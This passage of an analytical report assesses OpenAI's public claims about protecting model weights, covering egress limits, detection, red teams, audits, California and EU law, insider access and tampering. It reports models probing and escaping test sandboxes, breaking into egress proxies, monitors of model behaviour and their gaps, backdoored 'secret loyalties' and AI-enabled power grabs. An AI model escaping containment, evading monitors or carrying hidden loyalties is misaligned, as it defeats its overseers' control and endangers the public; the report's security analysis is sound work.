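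OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models try to get online and cross internal boundaries. The models found flaws, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and that it expected future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. This is more informative than a claim that the environment is secure, but OpenAI chose the test and reported the result itself. The day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL.

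Training without Internet access also makes some thefts by people harder. If a training job can't reach any website, an attacker who takes it over can't upload the weights to an approved one. But the job still has to read from and write to storage, and researchers still need some way to work with the results. An employee with permission to read the weights could try to copy them out through a laptop or another part of the environment, so blocking Internet access during training doesn't replace controls on people.

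### Grading the egress claims

Only someone with access to OpenAI's systems can check its 2024 claim that the research environment blocks outbound traffic to hosts that aren't on an allowlist. An auditor would search the records of outbound connections for unlisted destinations. She would also run a harmless program in each cluster that tries to reach an unlisted site. A successful connection would contradict the claim unless OpenAI could show an approved exception.

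The July incident doesn't settle whether the claim was true in June 2024, because it happened two years later and an environment can refuse every direct connection to an unlisted host and still have an indirect route out. But it does show why confirming the rule isn't enough. An auditor who wants to assess the risk of exfiltration should ask to send a large dummy file out through each permitted destination, each shared service and a researcher's laptop, and record how much gets through before somebody stops it.

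An auditor couldn't check whether OpenAI keeps its allowlist "short" as the word is used here, because 500 entries might be short for a company of its size. The October 2026 rule is easier to test, because a single live connection from a frontier training job to the Internet would violate it, whatever the destination. The auditor would still need OpenAI's list of which models count as frontier models and which jobs count as training.

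The owner of a website that receives unexpected traffic may be able to trace it to OpenAI. KSL reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its AI agents. These organisations could use their logs to confirm that traffic reached them, but without OpenAI's network map and allowlist they couldn't tell whether it came from the research environment or broke the egress rule.

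## Detection, testing, audits and legal duties

Almost every check described so far requires inside access to OpenAI. In June 2024 the company said that internal and external red teams had attacked its defences, and that a consultancy had tried to break into its research environment. It published no results from these tests. Since then, California and the European Union have made some security disclosures compulsory, and OpenAI has agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor.

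### Detection

OpenAI wrote that it had "a mosaic of detective controls" behind its other defences and was deliberately withholding the details. Detective controls flag actions so that someone can step in, but don't block them. They matter most against people whom the other controls let through. For example, if a researcher with a valid access grant usually opens two saved copies of a model a week and one night opens forty, she will pass every access check, and only a comparison with her usual behaviour would reveal the change.

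Such comparisons produce many false alarms. Suppose people and programs open weight files 10,000 times a day, and one opening a year is a theft. A detector that catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent openings raises about 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, and at most one real alarm a year. Staff who must read them all will soon stop reading them closely.

The word "mosaic" suggests that OpenAI combines several weak signals, which can reduce false alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates but its errors were independent, requiring both to fire would cut false alarms to about one a day, but it would also lower the chance of catching the theft from 90% to 81%.

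OpenAI has a good reason to hide how its detectors work, because a thief who knew that an alert fired at 100 gigabytes would copy 90. That reason is weaker for test results, since OpenAI could report how long its staff took to notice the last simulated theft without revealing what alerted them.

Only someone with access can check OpenAI's claim that it has detection tools, and two working alarms would probably be enough to make that claim true. The claim that these tools "backstop" the rest can't be checked as written, because OpenAI gives no detection rate or time limit.

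### A target with a number in it

By contrast, an auditor could check whether OpenAI meets the 30-minute alert target in its August 2026 post. The auditor could compare the time of each flag in the activity log with the time of its alert, and count the alerts that took longer than 30 minutes.

The target concerns the behaviour of AI models. The monitor's first stage inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and later stages examine its reasoning and use of tools. The monitor cannot detect an employee copying a weight file by hand, because this involves no model activity.

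Even as a target for models, it has gaps. Time is measured from when the system flags something, so behaviour that the system misses never counts as late. The word "aim" also leaves open how many late alerts would amount to failure. Still, outsiders can use the number to say something definite about a real event. In the September failure, monitoring met the target, but the work continued for two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes they had to respond.

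In the same post, OpenAI admits that although it had long monitored its models, it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run that used tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. Before the expansion, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored its models. Readers of the 2024 claim that OpenAI "maintains a mosaic of detective controls" should likewise ask which parts of the research environment those controls cover.

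### Red teams and penetration tests

A *penetration test* starts with a contract that lists the systems to attack and the time available. The testers might get two weeks, a range of network addresses and one ordinary employee's account. They try to find as many exploitable flaws as they can, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and deliver a list ranked by severity.

A *red team* starts from a goal, such as getting a dummy weight file out of the building. It picks its own route, such as a fake login page or an unlocked door, and few of the defenders know about the exercise. A red team may use one flaw and leave many others unlisted, but it tests whether anyone notices the attack, which a penetration test mostly doesn't.

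OpenAI wrote that internal and external red teams simulate adversaries, and that the internal team performs "deep assessments against our priorities". It also said that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tested the research environment. An internal team knows the systems and can take months over a single attack, but its members work for the company whose defences they criticise. OpenAI doesn't say who they report to or what the priorities were.

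The claim about the consultancy is better than most in the post because it implies that records exist outside OpenAI, namely a contract and presumably a report. Only someone with access to those records could check the claim. OpenAI doesn't name the firm, so outsiders don't know whom to ask, and confidentiality terms would probably stop the firm from answering anyway.

The sentence also gives no results from the test. It would still be true if the testers had reached the weights on their first afternoon, examined only one cluster for a week, or done the test in 2022. The missing date matters because a reader can't tell whether the consultancy did its test before or after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that William Saunders described to the Senate, or whether the consultancy found them.

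OpenAI could safely publish the year, rough scope, number of serious findings and share it had fixed, though publishing the full test report would be foolish. It gives similar details about other tests. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI disclosed that 19 biologists had spent about 380 hours trying to get around the model's safeguards and had reported 46 potential ways to do so, 3 of which yielded practically useful information. OpenAI also named the outside firms, gave one firm's hours and another's success rate, and admitted that the UK AI Security Institute had found an attack that evaded every layer of safeguards. The card's section on protecting the model's weights is two short paragraphs long and contains no test results.

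OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the closest thing to a published test of the infrastructure. OpenAI asked the model to break into 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10, including one of three egress proxies. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

OpenAI replies that its security doesn't depend on these components, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. That may well be right, but the July 2026 incident is a reason to want a test of those surrounding layers. The exercise measured the model's skill, and OpenAI didn't report a matching test of the layers in that evaluation.

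### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Red teams and penetration testers attack a system, while auditors mostly check whether a company does what it says it does. *SOC 2* is an American format for an accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor samples records from a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the cases where a control failed.

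*ISO 27001* is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and reviews them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

| | What a good result supports | Who usually sees the details | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Testers found these flaws in these systems in the time allowed | The company, sometimes major customers | Systems outside the contract, and slow attacks |
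| Red team exercise | A capable attacker did or didn't reach a goal, and staff did or didn't notice | The company | Every route the team didn't try |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The company's stated controls worked over a period | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Controls the company never listed |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing security risks | Anyone can usually see the certificate, and few can see the audit report | Whether a particular control would stop a particular thief |

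The company helps set the scope of both kinds of audit. An ISO certificate includes a short scope statement naming the services, offices or systems it covers. In a SOC 2 report, the company's managers describe the system, and the auditor tests the controls in that description. The managers may exclude a cloud provider's controls and rely on the provider's own report.

A certificate for "ChatGPT Enterprise and the API" would therefore cover the systems that serve business customers but could leave out every training cluster. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT Enterprise as SOC 2 compliant when it launched the product in August 2023. Ten months later, in the June post, it was still "exploring compliance regimes" for the research environment. OpenAI apparently had an audit of the product but not yet of the environment where it kept unreleased weights.

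OpenAI explained that protecting weights is an unusual problem and that a standard for it would need some customisation. This is fair, because an ordinary auditor can check that a company approves access and removes leavers' accounts, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 limits how fast data may leave a training cluster. OpenAI said it was looking at existing standards plus custom controls, and mentioned work by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and by NIST, the US standards agency.

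The more demanding *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires every system that needs direct access to the weights to be inside a "Weight Enclave", a network isolated except for controlled channels through which staff can deploy code and query the model. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only authorised software. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the limit on outgoing traffic must travel on encrypted physical media.

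An auditor could check each of those rules with a yes-or-no test, but complying with them would be difficult. The standard lists training across several sites as an open question, and OpenAI now trains frontier models at more than one site. OpenAI's 2026 framework doesn't mention SL5.

### The 2026 framework beside the 2024 post

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the closest thing to an update of the June 2024 post, although OpenAI wrote it for regulators and only two of its twenty pages cover security. The table compares its claims with those from 2024.

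| Control | June 2024 post | 2026 framework | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of weights | No mention | At rest and in transit | Who holds the keys, and any protection in memory |
| Multi-factor login | Risk-based checks at sign-in, with no login method given | An example of the access controls on unreleased weights | Which methods count, and whether every route needs them |
| Multi-party approval | Required for access to weight storage | Another example of the same access controls | The number of approvers |
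| Logging | "Auditability" as an aim | "Detailed logging" of access to weights | What OpenAI logs, for how long, and who reads it |
| Outbound traffic | Refused unless the destination is on a list | "Restricted egress by default" where models run | The list, and what "restricted" permits |
| Personnel screening | No mention | OpenAI screens and regularly trains employees and contractors | How deep the checks go and how often OpenAI repeats them |
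| Audits and tests | Red teams, one penetration test, compliance under exploration | Red teams, penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification | Whether the audits cover the research environment |

The framework adds encryption, screening, and access controls and inspections at the buildings that house the machines. Most entries that appear in both documents have not become more precise, and a few have become less precise. The 2024 statement "Network traffic to hosts not on the allowlist is denied" would be false if a single connection to an unlisted host got through. The framework's phrase "Restricted egress by default" could describe that rule or a much looser one, and it refers to running models, while the 2024 sentence covered the whole research environment.

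OpenAI still hedges in one place, writing that the granting of access to weights through an interface "may be monitored and logged". This seems inconsistent with the promise of detailed logging on the same page.

The larger problem is that the framework doesn't reproduce the scope statement for OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification, so it leaves unclear whether the certificate covers the clusters where OpenAI trains models. OpenAI says that its security programme protects model weights, but this doesn't establish that the certificate covers those clusters. OpenAI also describes the programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards for cloud services and privacy. A company can align itself with a standard without an outside check, so only the certification is evidence of an audit.

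OpenAI says near the start of the framework that its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally". The security section concerns unreleased weights, so it presumably applies more broadly. An auditor should still ask whether that section covers a half-trained model that nobody outside the training team has used.

The framework has one clear advantage over the post, which only described a single point in time. Material changes to the framework go to a committee of the board, and OpenAI promises to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. It also promises to fully assess the document at least once a year.

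### Do the system cards refer back to the post?

OpenAI probably refers to the June 2024 post in its 2025 GPT-5 system card. It writes there that it takes a layered approach to protecting its weights, "As we have previously described", and lists access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring. The list closely follows the post, although the sentence doesn't name the post and the card's references don't include it. If OpenAI does mean this post, it was relying on a fourteen-month-old description of its security to support the launch of its newest model.

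In 2024, OpenAI called unreleased weights core intellectual property. In the GPT-5 system card, it also worries that someone could steal a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and use it to make a biological weapon. OpenAI bases its case that its safeguards are good enough on three claims, one of which is that it protects against this threat.

The other two claims concern people who use the model through OpenAI's service, and the card has pages of test results on that use. The card's list of remaining risks doesn't include theft. On security, the card adds that OpenAI has "purpose-built detections" for "high-risk model weights" and teams for detection and response, threat intelligence and insider risk. It doesn't define "high-risk".

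In 2026 the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each had a section called "Security Controls", at most about a page long. By September, in the Astra card's passage on internal use, OpenAI attributed its stricter controls, including encryption of saved states, to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. It didn't mention the 2024 post there.

OpenAI also says that the published account of its safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which includes details that might help attackers. That report informed the company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the company's leaders can accept or reject those recommendations and a committee of the board oversees their decisions, so the whole process is internal to OpenAI.

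### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The law may not cover a capable model trained with less computing power.

Such a developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must include the company's approach to securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company that accurately described weak security and kept to it would comply with this part of the law.

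A company may remove details from the framework it publishes to protect trade secrets, public safety or its own cybersecurity. It must then say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It is easier for a company to publish a short, general description, which may need no redactions.

The Act forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Fines of that size are trivial for OpenAI, but a lawsuit might matter more because it could force the company to hand over the logs and settings that an outsider needs to check its claims.

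This gives some of the 2026 sentences a legal force that the 2024 post never had. If OpenAI gave an engineer access to unreleased model weights with only one person's approval, a reader of the June post could only complain, but the attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken its own framework. OpenAI would answer that the framework gives multi-party approval as an example of a control and doesn't say it applies every time, and it might win. Companies therefore have more reason to word their commitments vaguely once those commitments are legally enforceable.

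The attorney general would also have to learn of the violation. The Act protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities, but it gives less protection to an engineer in another department, who may be the one who sees the approval log.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers wouldn't have to report a spy copying a model if no one was hurt.

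### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for their most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI's framework treats the Code as binding on its Irish subsidiary.

Under the security part of the Code, a company must set a goal that names the kinds of attacker it means to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then meet that goal by adopting the measures listed in an appendix or others that achieve the same objectives.

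The security table in OpenAI's framework follows that appendix almost heading for heading, which probably explains why screening and building inspections appeared in 2026. It is informative to see what OpenAI left out along the way. Three items from the appendix would answer questions that the June post raised:

- The Code lists an internal register of every device and location that stores weights. OpenAI's public text doesn't mention one.
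- It calls for a review at least every six months of who and what has access to the weights. OpenAI promises "regular review".
- It lists confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory, where appropriate. OpenAI proposed something similar for AI chips in May 2024 and doesn't claim it in the framework.

OpenAI may do all of this and may have told the regulator so. Under the Code, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the company's full framework and a report on each model that covers the security goal, the measures and how the measures meet the goal. The company publishes only a summary, where one is needed to deal with the risks, and can remove anything that would weaken its security or expose commercial secrets. The AI Office may therefore already know which attackers OpenAI is trying to keep out, even though OpenAI's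 published security section doesn't cover this.

The Code is stricter about theft than California's law. It gives a company five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the exfiltration of its weights.

The penalties are larger too. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties under the Act or for giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers. The rule on misleading information covers what a company tells the Commission, so it doesn't directly apply to a blog post or the public summary. But a false summary would be risky if the Commission later asked for the records behind it.

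### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires OpenAI to publish an outside audit of its weight security. A political accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 may lead to an audit of some kind. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports.

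The dates were announced in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, says the companies will hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

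OpenAI can abandon these commitments without breaking a law. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. It is still more than OpenAI offered in 2024, when the company didn't name its tester or give a date. In January, anyone will be able to see whether OpenAI says it has hired someone, and probably whom.

However, the audit may not examine how well model weights are protected. The controls in the accord concern models' capabilities and behavior, including whether they break into other systems. In the White House statement, the auditor's role is "to monitor model safety", which an auditor could do thoroughly without checking who has access to the weights.

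Controls that contain a model also hinder some thieves, but those in the accord don't obviously cover an employee with a valid access grant and a laptop. OpenAI's contract with the auditor will determine whether the audit covers such an employee. OpenAI could publish the audit's scope without revealing any findings.

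## What the post leaves unstated

In the June 2024 post and the 2026 framework, OpenAI doesn't say how many people can read its model weights, whether executives follow the same rules as researchers, or what would stop someone from secretly altering a model. An auditor with full access to the company would need to ask about all three. OpenAI may have good answers. Whether it should publish them depends on how much each would help an attacker, and some would help very little.

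### The number of people with access

Anyone with permission to read weights could steal them, give in to a bribe or a threat, or lose control of an account. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being the source of a theft, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is would be about 2% a year with 20 people, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Whatever the true figure is, cutting the number of people reduces the total risk. Approval rules and expiry dates instead reduce the risk each person poses.

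RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts on how to protect model weights from theft. It concluded that reducing the number of people with access is critical for protecting against insiders and outsiders who pose as them. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

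RAND describes five levels of security. At the third, which should stop insiders and criminal groups but not the leading state hackers, it sets separate limits for different kinds of access:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections.
- Up to 20 may make copies.

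These separate limits reduce the conflict between security and research. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need almost 21 years to steal a one-terabyte model compressed to 250 gigabytes. Fifty researchers working together would need only five months, so the number of accounts with a quota also needs a firm limit. But many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, need unrestricted access to the weights.

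OpenAI has not published how many people have permission to read its model weights. William Saunders's testimony doesn't include that number, because his "hundreds of other engineers" were people he said could get around the controls. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it had "a series of research environments", so a count for one environment could leave out people who can read a copy of the weights in another.

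A count of readers would also leave out AccessManager's administrators, who may not have permission to read the weights but may be able to grant it to themselves. If 20 people could read the weights and 60 administrators could each add themselves, the number of people who could get access would be closer to 80. OpenAI would need to publish both numbers and say how many administrators can grant themselves access alone.

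An attacker would gain little from a range such as "fewer than 50". Names, teams and job titles would be far more useful, because they would show whom to bribe or whose account to hijack. A high number might make OpenAI look like an easier target than its competitors, but that is mostly a reason to reduce the number.

### Executives

OpenAI described AccessManager under a heading about access "for Researchers and Developers". It didn't mention executives. They don't need to read weight files to run a company, but they can pressure administrators and approvers.

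At its third level, RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each authorised copy of a full set of weights. This makes the executive answerable for the copy, but it works less well if the requester is that executive's boss. At the fourth level, RAND wants the company to vet investors and others in positions of influence, and to have a security team with the power to refuse to compromise security for other parts of the company.

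OpenAI could say in two sentences whether the approval rules apply to the chief executive and who can waive them. Publishing this wouldn't weaken the controls. If the rules do apply, it might even discourage attackers from targeting executives' accounts, because they would know that hijacking one wouldn't give them access to the weights.

### Using a model without copying it

Most of the controls in the June post are meant to stop files from leaving. They do little to restrict an employee who types requests into an unreleased model through an internal interface, because the weights stay where they are. A program that already has permission reads them, and the employee gets back only text.

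Stealing a model carries different risks from misusing it inside OpenAI. A thief escapes OpenAI's control but must find enough hardware to run the model. An insider who misuses the model relies on OpenAI's machines, so the company could log the requests and cut off access. Until it does, the insider may have far more computing power than a thief and the newest version of the model, perhaps one not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

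*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could become a political danger. Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom can refuse or warn the public. If AI systems could do that work, a very small group might succeed with little human help. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few insiders could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development.

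Exclusive access is the most relevant route here because the insiders do not need to steal anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern AI systems they use internally, describes a similar hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, some of them start using it to gain power for themselves.

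The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of capable people, and on courts, armies and competing AI developers failing to stop the group in time. Readers who think this unlikely may still have reason to support requiring a log of how executives use the most capable models, because it takes little effort and would also help catch more ordinary misuse, such as industrial espionage.

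Theft of a model and misuse of it by staff can call for opposite remedies. If OpenAI gave only ten people access to a new model, theft would be less likely, but fewer colleagues would be able to notice if those ten misused it. It would be better to let few people read or copy the weights and more people use the model, with a record of everyone's use that the users can't edit.

OpenAI did not discuss internal use in its June 2024 post. Its 2026 framework limits "interface access to model parameters" to authorised personnel and makes that access subject to monitoring. The phrase could cover every employee who chats with an unreleased model, or only researchers whose programs query the weights more directly. Under the same framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. Approving a model this way may not involve approving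 each person's use or purpose.

The framework covers the risks of hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI does not list misuse by its own leaders as a risk to assess, though a group inside the company that used a model to seize power might hack or manipulate people to do it.

OpenAI could safely disclose whether it logs all staff use of unreleased models, including use by executives, and who reviews the logs. It could also publish roughly how many people can use versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. It should keep secret what triggers a review, because an insider who knew the triggers could avoid them.

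### Protection against tampering

In its threat model, OpenAI says it wants to protect weights from "compromise" as well as exfiltration. Compromise could include tampering, but the four measures OpenAI lists for weights deal with read access, where the weights can go, and detection.

Stealing a model's weights requires permission to read them, while sabotage requires permission to change them or the things that produce them. A saboteur might, for example, make a model write insecure code for one particular customer. The model would still work normally for everyone else, so ordinary tests might miss the change. The secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe are another form of tampering, which a company's own leaders might order.

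One common defence is a digital signature. When a training job saves a model, software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before another machine loads the file, it recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has changed even one number, the fingerprints won't match and the machine can reject the file.

Signing a model's weights doesn't help if a saboteur acts before the signing. Training is supposed to change the weights, so there is no correct value to compare them with while it runs. Someone who slips harmful examples into the training data, or edits the training program, will produce a bad model with a valid signature. To catch that, OpenAI would need a reliable record of the code and data behind each model, and reviews of changes to both. OpenAI requires approval for code merged into the branch from which it builds infrastructure,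 but it doesn't say whether a similar rule covers training code and data.

RAND left sabotage of the models themselves outside its study, but it recommends keeping a protected, read-only copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights and frequently comparing the running versions with it. This method could also protect other parts of the system. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI names integrity, or protection against unauthorised changes, as one of its aims but doesn't describe how it protects the integrity of weights.

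If OpenAI signs its model weights and checks the signatures before use, saying so would reveal little that helps an attacker, because the method is well known and its security depends on keeping the signing key secret.

### Staff at cloud companies

AccessManager manages access for OpenAI's own staff. It can't stop a cloud company's technician who is authorized to work on the hardware, or an engineer there who administers the software underneath OpenAI's virtual machines. Those people may be able to reach weights while they are decrypted in memory, unless the cloud company's own controls or special hardware prevent it.

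In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". "Distribute" could mean that Microsoft ran its own copies or only stored OpenAI's files. OpenAI didn't specify there how many Microsoft employees could read the weights or whose approval they needed.

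RAND's third level bars outside services from accessing the weights and requires that the machines storing the weights not be shared with other organisations, as cloud machines often are. This is difficult for a company that rents its computers. OpenAI recognised the problem in May 2024, when it proposed isolating weights from cloud companies' engineers, but it didn't claim in June to have done so. Since then it has begun training at a site with Oracle as well, so the same concern may apply to a second company's staff.

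OpenAI could publish how many outside companies have staff who could technically reach decrypted weights, and whether those staff need OpenAI's consent each time. Disclosing which buildings hold the weights or when maintenance crews visit would be riskier. The main obstacle may be commercial, because OpenAI's suppliers would also have to agree to the disclosure.

### Exceptions to the rules

OpenAI says it sometimes allows exceptions to its rules with "appropriate compensating controls", but not how many it allowed or who judged the controls appropriate. The number affects how far a reader can rely on the post's other claims, since three hundred exceptions in a year, unlike three, would mean that the rules described only part of the environment.

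A well-run exception has a limited purpose, an owner and an end date. Suppose a team needs to download data from a website that isn't on the allowlist. The security team could allow the connection for one week, from a separate cluster that holds no weights, and watch the traffic. If the connection is still allowed after the download is finished, any weights later moved onto that cluster would be at risk.

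Exceptions can also undermine each other. One team might get unrestricted Internet access because its cluster can't read weight storage. Another might get permission to read weight storage from any cluster because clusters can't reach unlisted websites. Each exception is justified by a rule that the other removes. Somebody has to review all the exceptions together to notice this.

Whoever approves exceptions to the security rules should also be free to refuse them when a deadline is close. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees raised concerns with top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This concerns testing, not access to weights, and it doesn't show that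 anyone approved a bad exception, but it is a good reason to ask whether the people responsible for a release date can also approve exceptions.

The post could have given the number of current exceptions, the age of the oldest, and the rank of the person who must approve one. Unlike a list of the exceptions, these details wouldn't show an attacker where to look.

### Algorithmic secrets

OpenAI included "algorithmic secrets" among the assets its research infrastructure must protect, but it listed measures for model weights and none specifically for these secrets. Login checks, VPNs and limits on outbound traffic protect both to some extent, but they work much better for weights.

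*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, explains how protecting these insights differs from protecting weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the techniques and know-how that make models better are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Limiting how fast data can leave the servers can make stealing a terabyte take months, but it doesn't protect an idea short enough to fit in one paragraph.

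Algorithmic ideas can be very valuable. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor using methods 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing power to get the same result.

Their main recommendation is *compartmentalisation*, dividing information so that few people know all of it. A researcher improving one stage of training might see only the documents for that stage. This limits what any one person can leak, but also makes it harder for researchers to learn from one another. The strictest versions could restrict employees' travel and conversations. A company may reasonably decide to protect its weights more heavily than its ideas, but readers can't tell from the June post what OpenAI decided.

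#### The shared code repository

Reuters' reporting on OpenAI's shared code repository, in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), suggests that compartmentalisation was weak. The investigation also reports that some employees took concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology relatively easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

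Besides the code, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to the fuller version of the story that AsiaOne carried. The shared repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find the important parts, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Plumb reports that the outside researchers who reached the repository in 2026 did so in less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in OpenAI's public forum. They stopped before reading the source code.

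OpenAI replied that the repository holds no model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. It also said it had restricted who could access sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed this. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

The reply answers concerns about weights well, but it is weaker on algorithmic secrets because it covers only "much" of the most sensitive work, and code that OpenAI considers less sensitive may still reveal useful methods. The sources' anonymity makes their claims hard to test, but Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism publicly, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI has also changed course. According to one source, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a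 quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

#### The 2023 forum breach

In early 2023, according to press reports, a hacker got into an internal online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, and took details of the technology's design. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

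OpenAI reportedly said it didn't announce the breach because the hacker hadn't taken customers' or partners' data and appeared to be an individual with no government ties. The first reason is fair for customers. The second is less convincing, because a state could have used the same weakness. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, raised this concern.

OpenAI published its threat model about a month before news broke of a breach of its staff forum, and the post didn't mention the incident. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the breach when ITPro published its account. The hacker is not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms or results, but staff who discuss a model's design may well describe its algorithms in ordinary language. The forum wasn't part of the research clusters, so the breach doesn't make the post false, but it showed one way to obtain the secrets OpenAI said it was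 protecting without entering those clusters.

#### The recording device

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI had found a recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. They also say those meetings often covered confidential research and the company's technical progress.

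These are allegations. He is not charged with stealing weights, and the department's announcement doesn't establish what the device recorded, because its contents were encrypted. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors later accused him of being in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

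If the allegations are true, the controls in the June post were mostly irrelevant to the method used. Egress filters don't cover speech in a meeting room, and AccessManager doesn't control who plugs a device into a television. Building searches and staff who notice odd objects are more useful here, and OpenAI deserves credit for finding the device within about two days.

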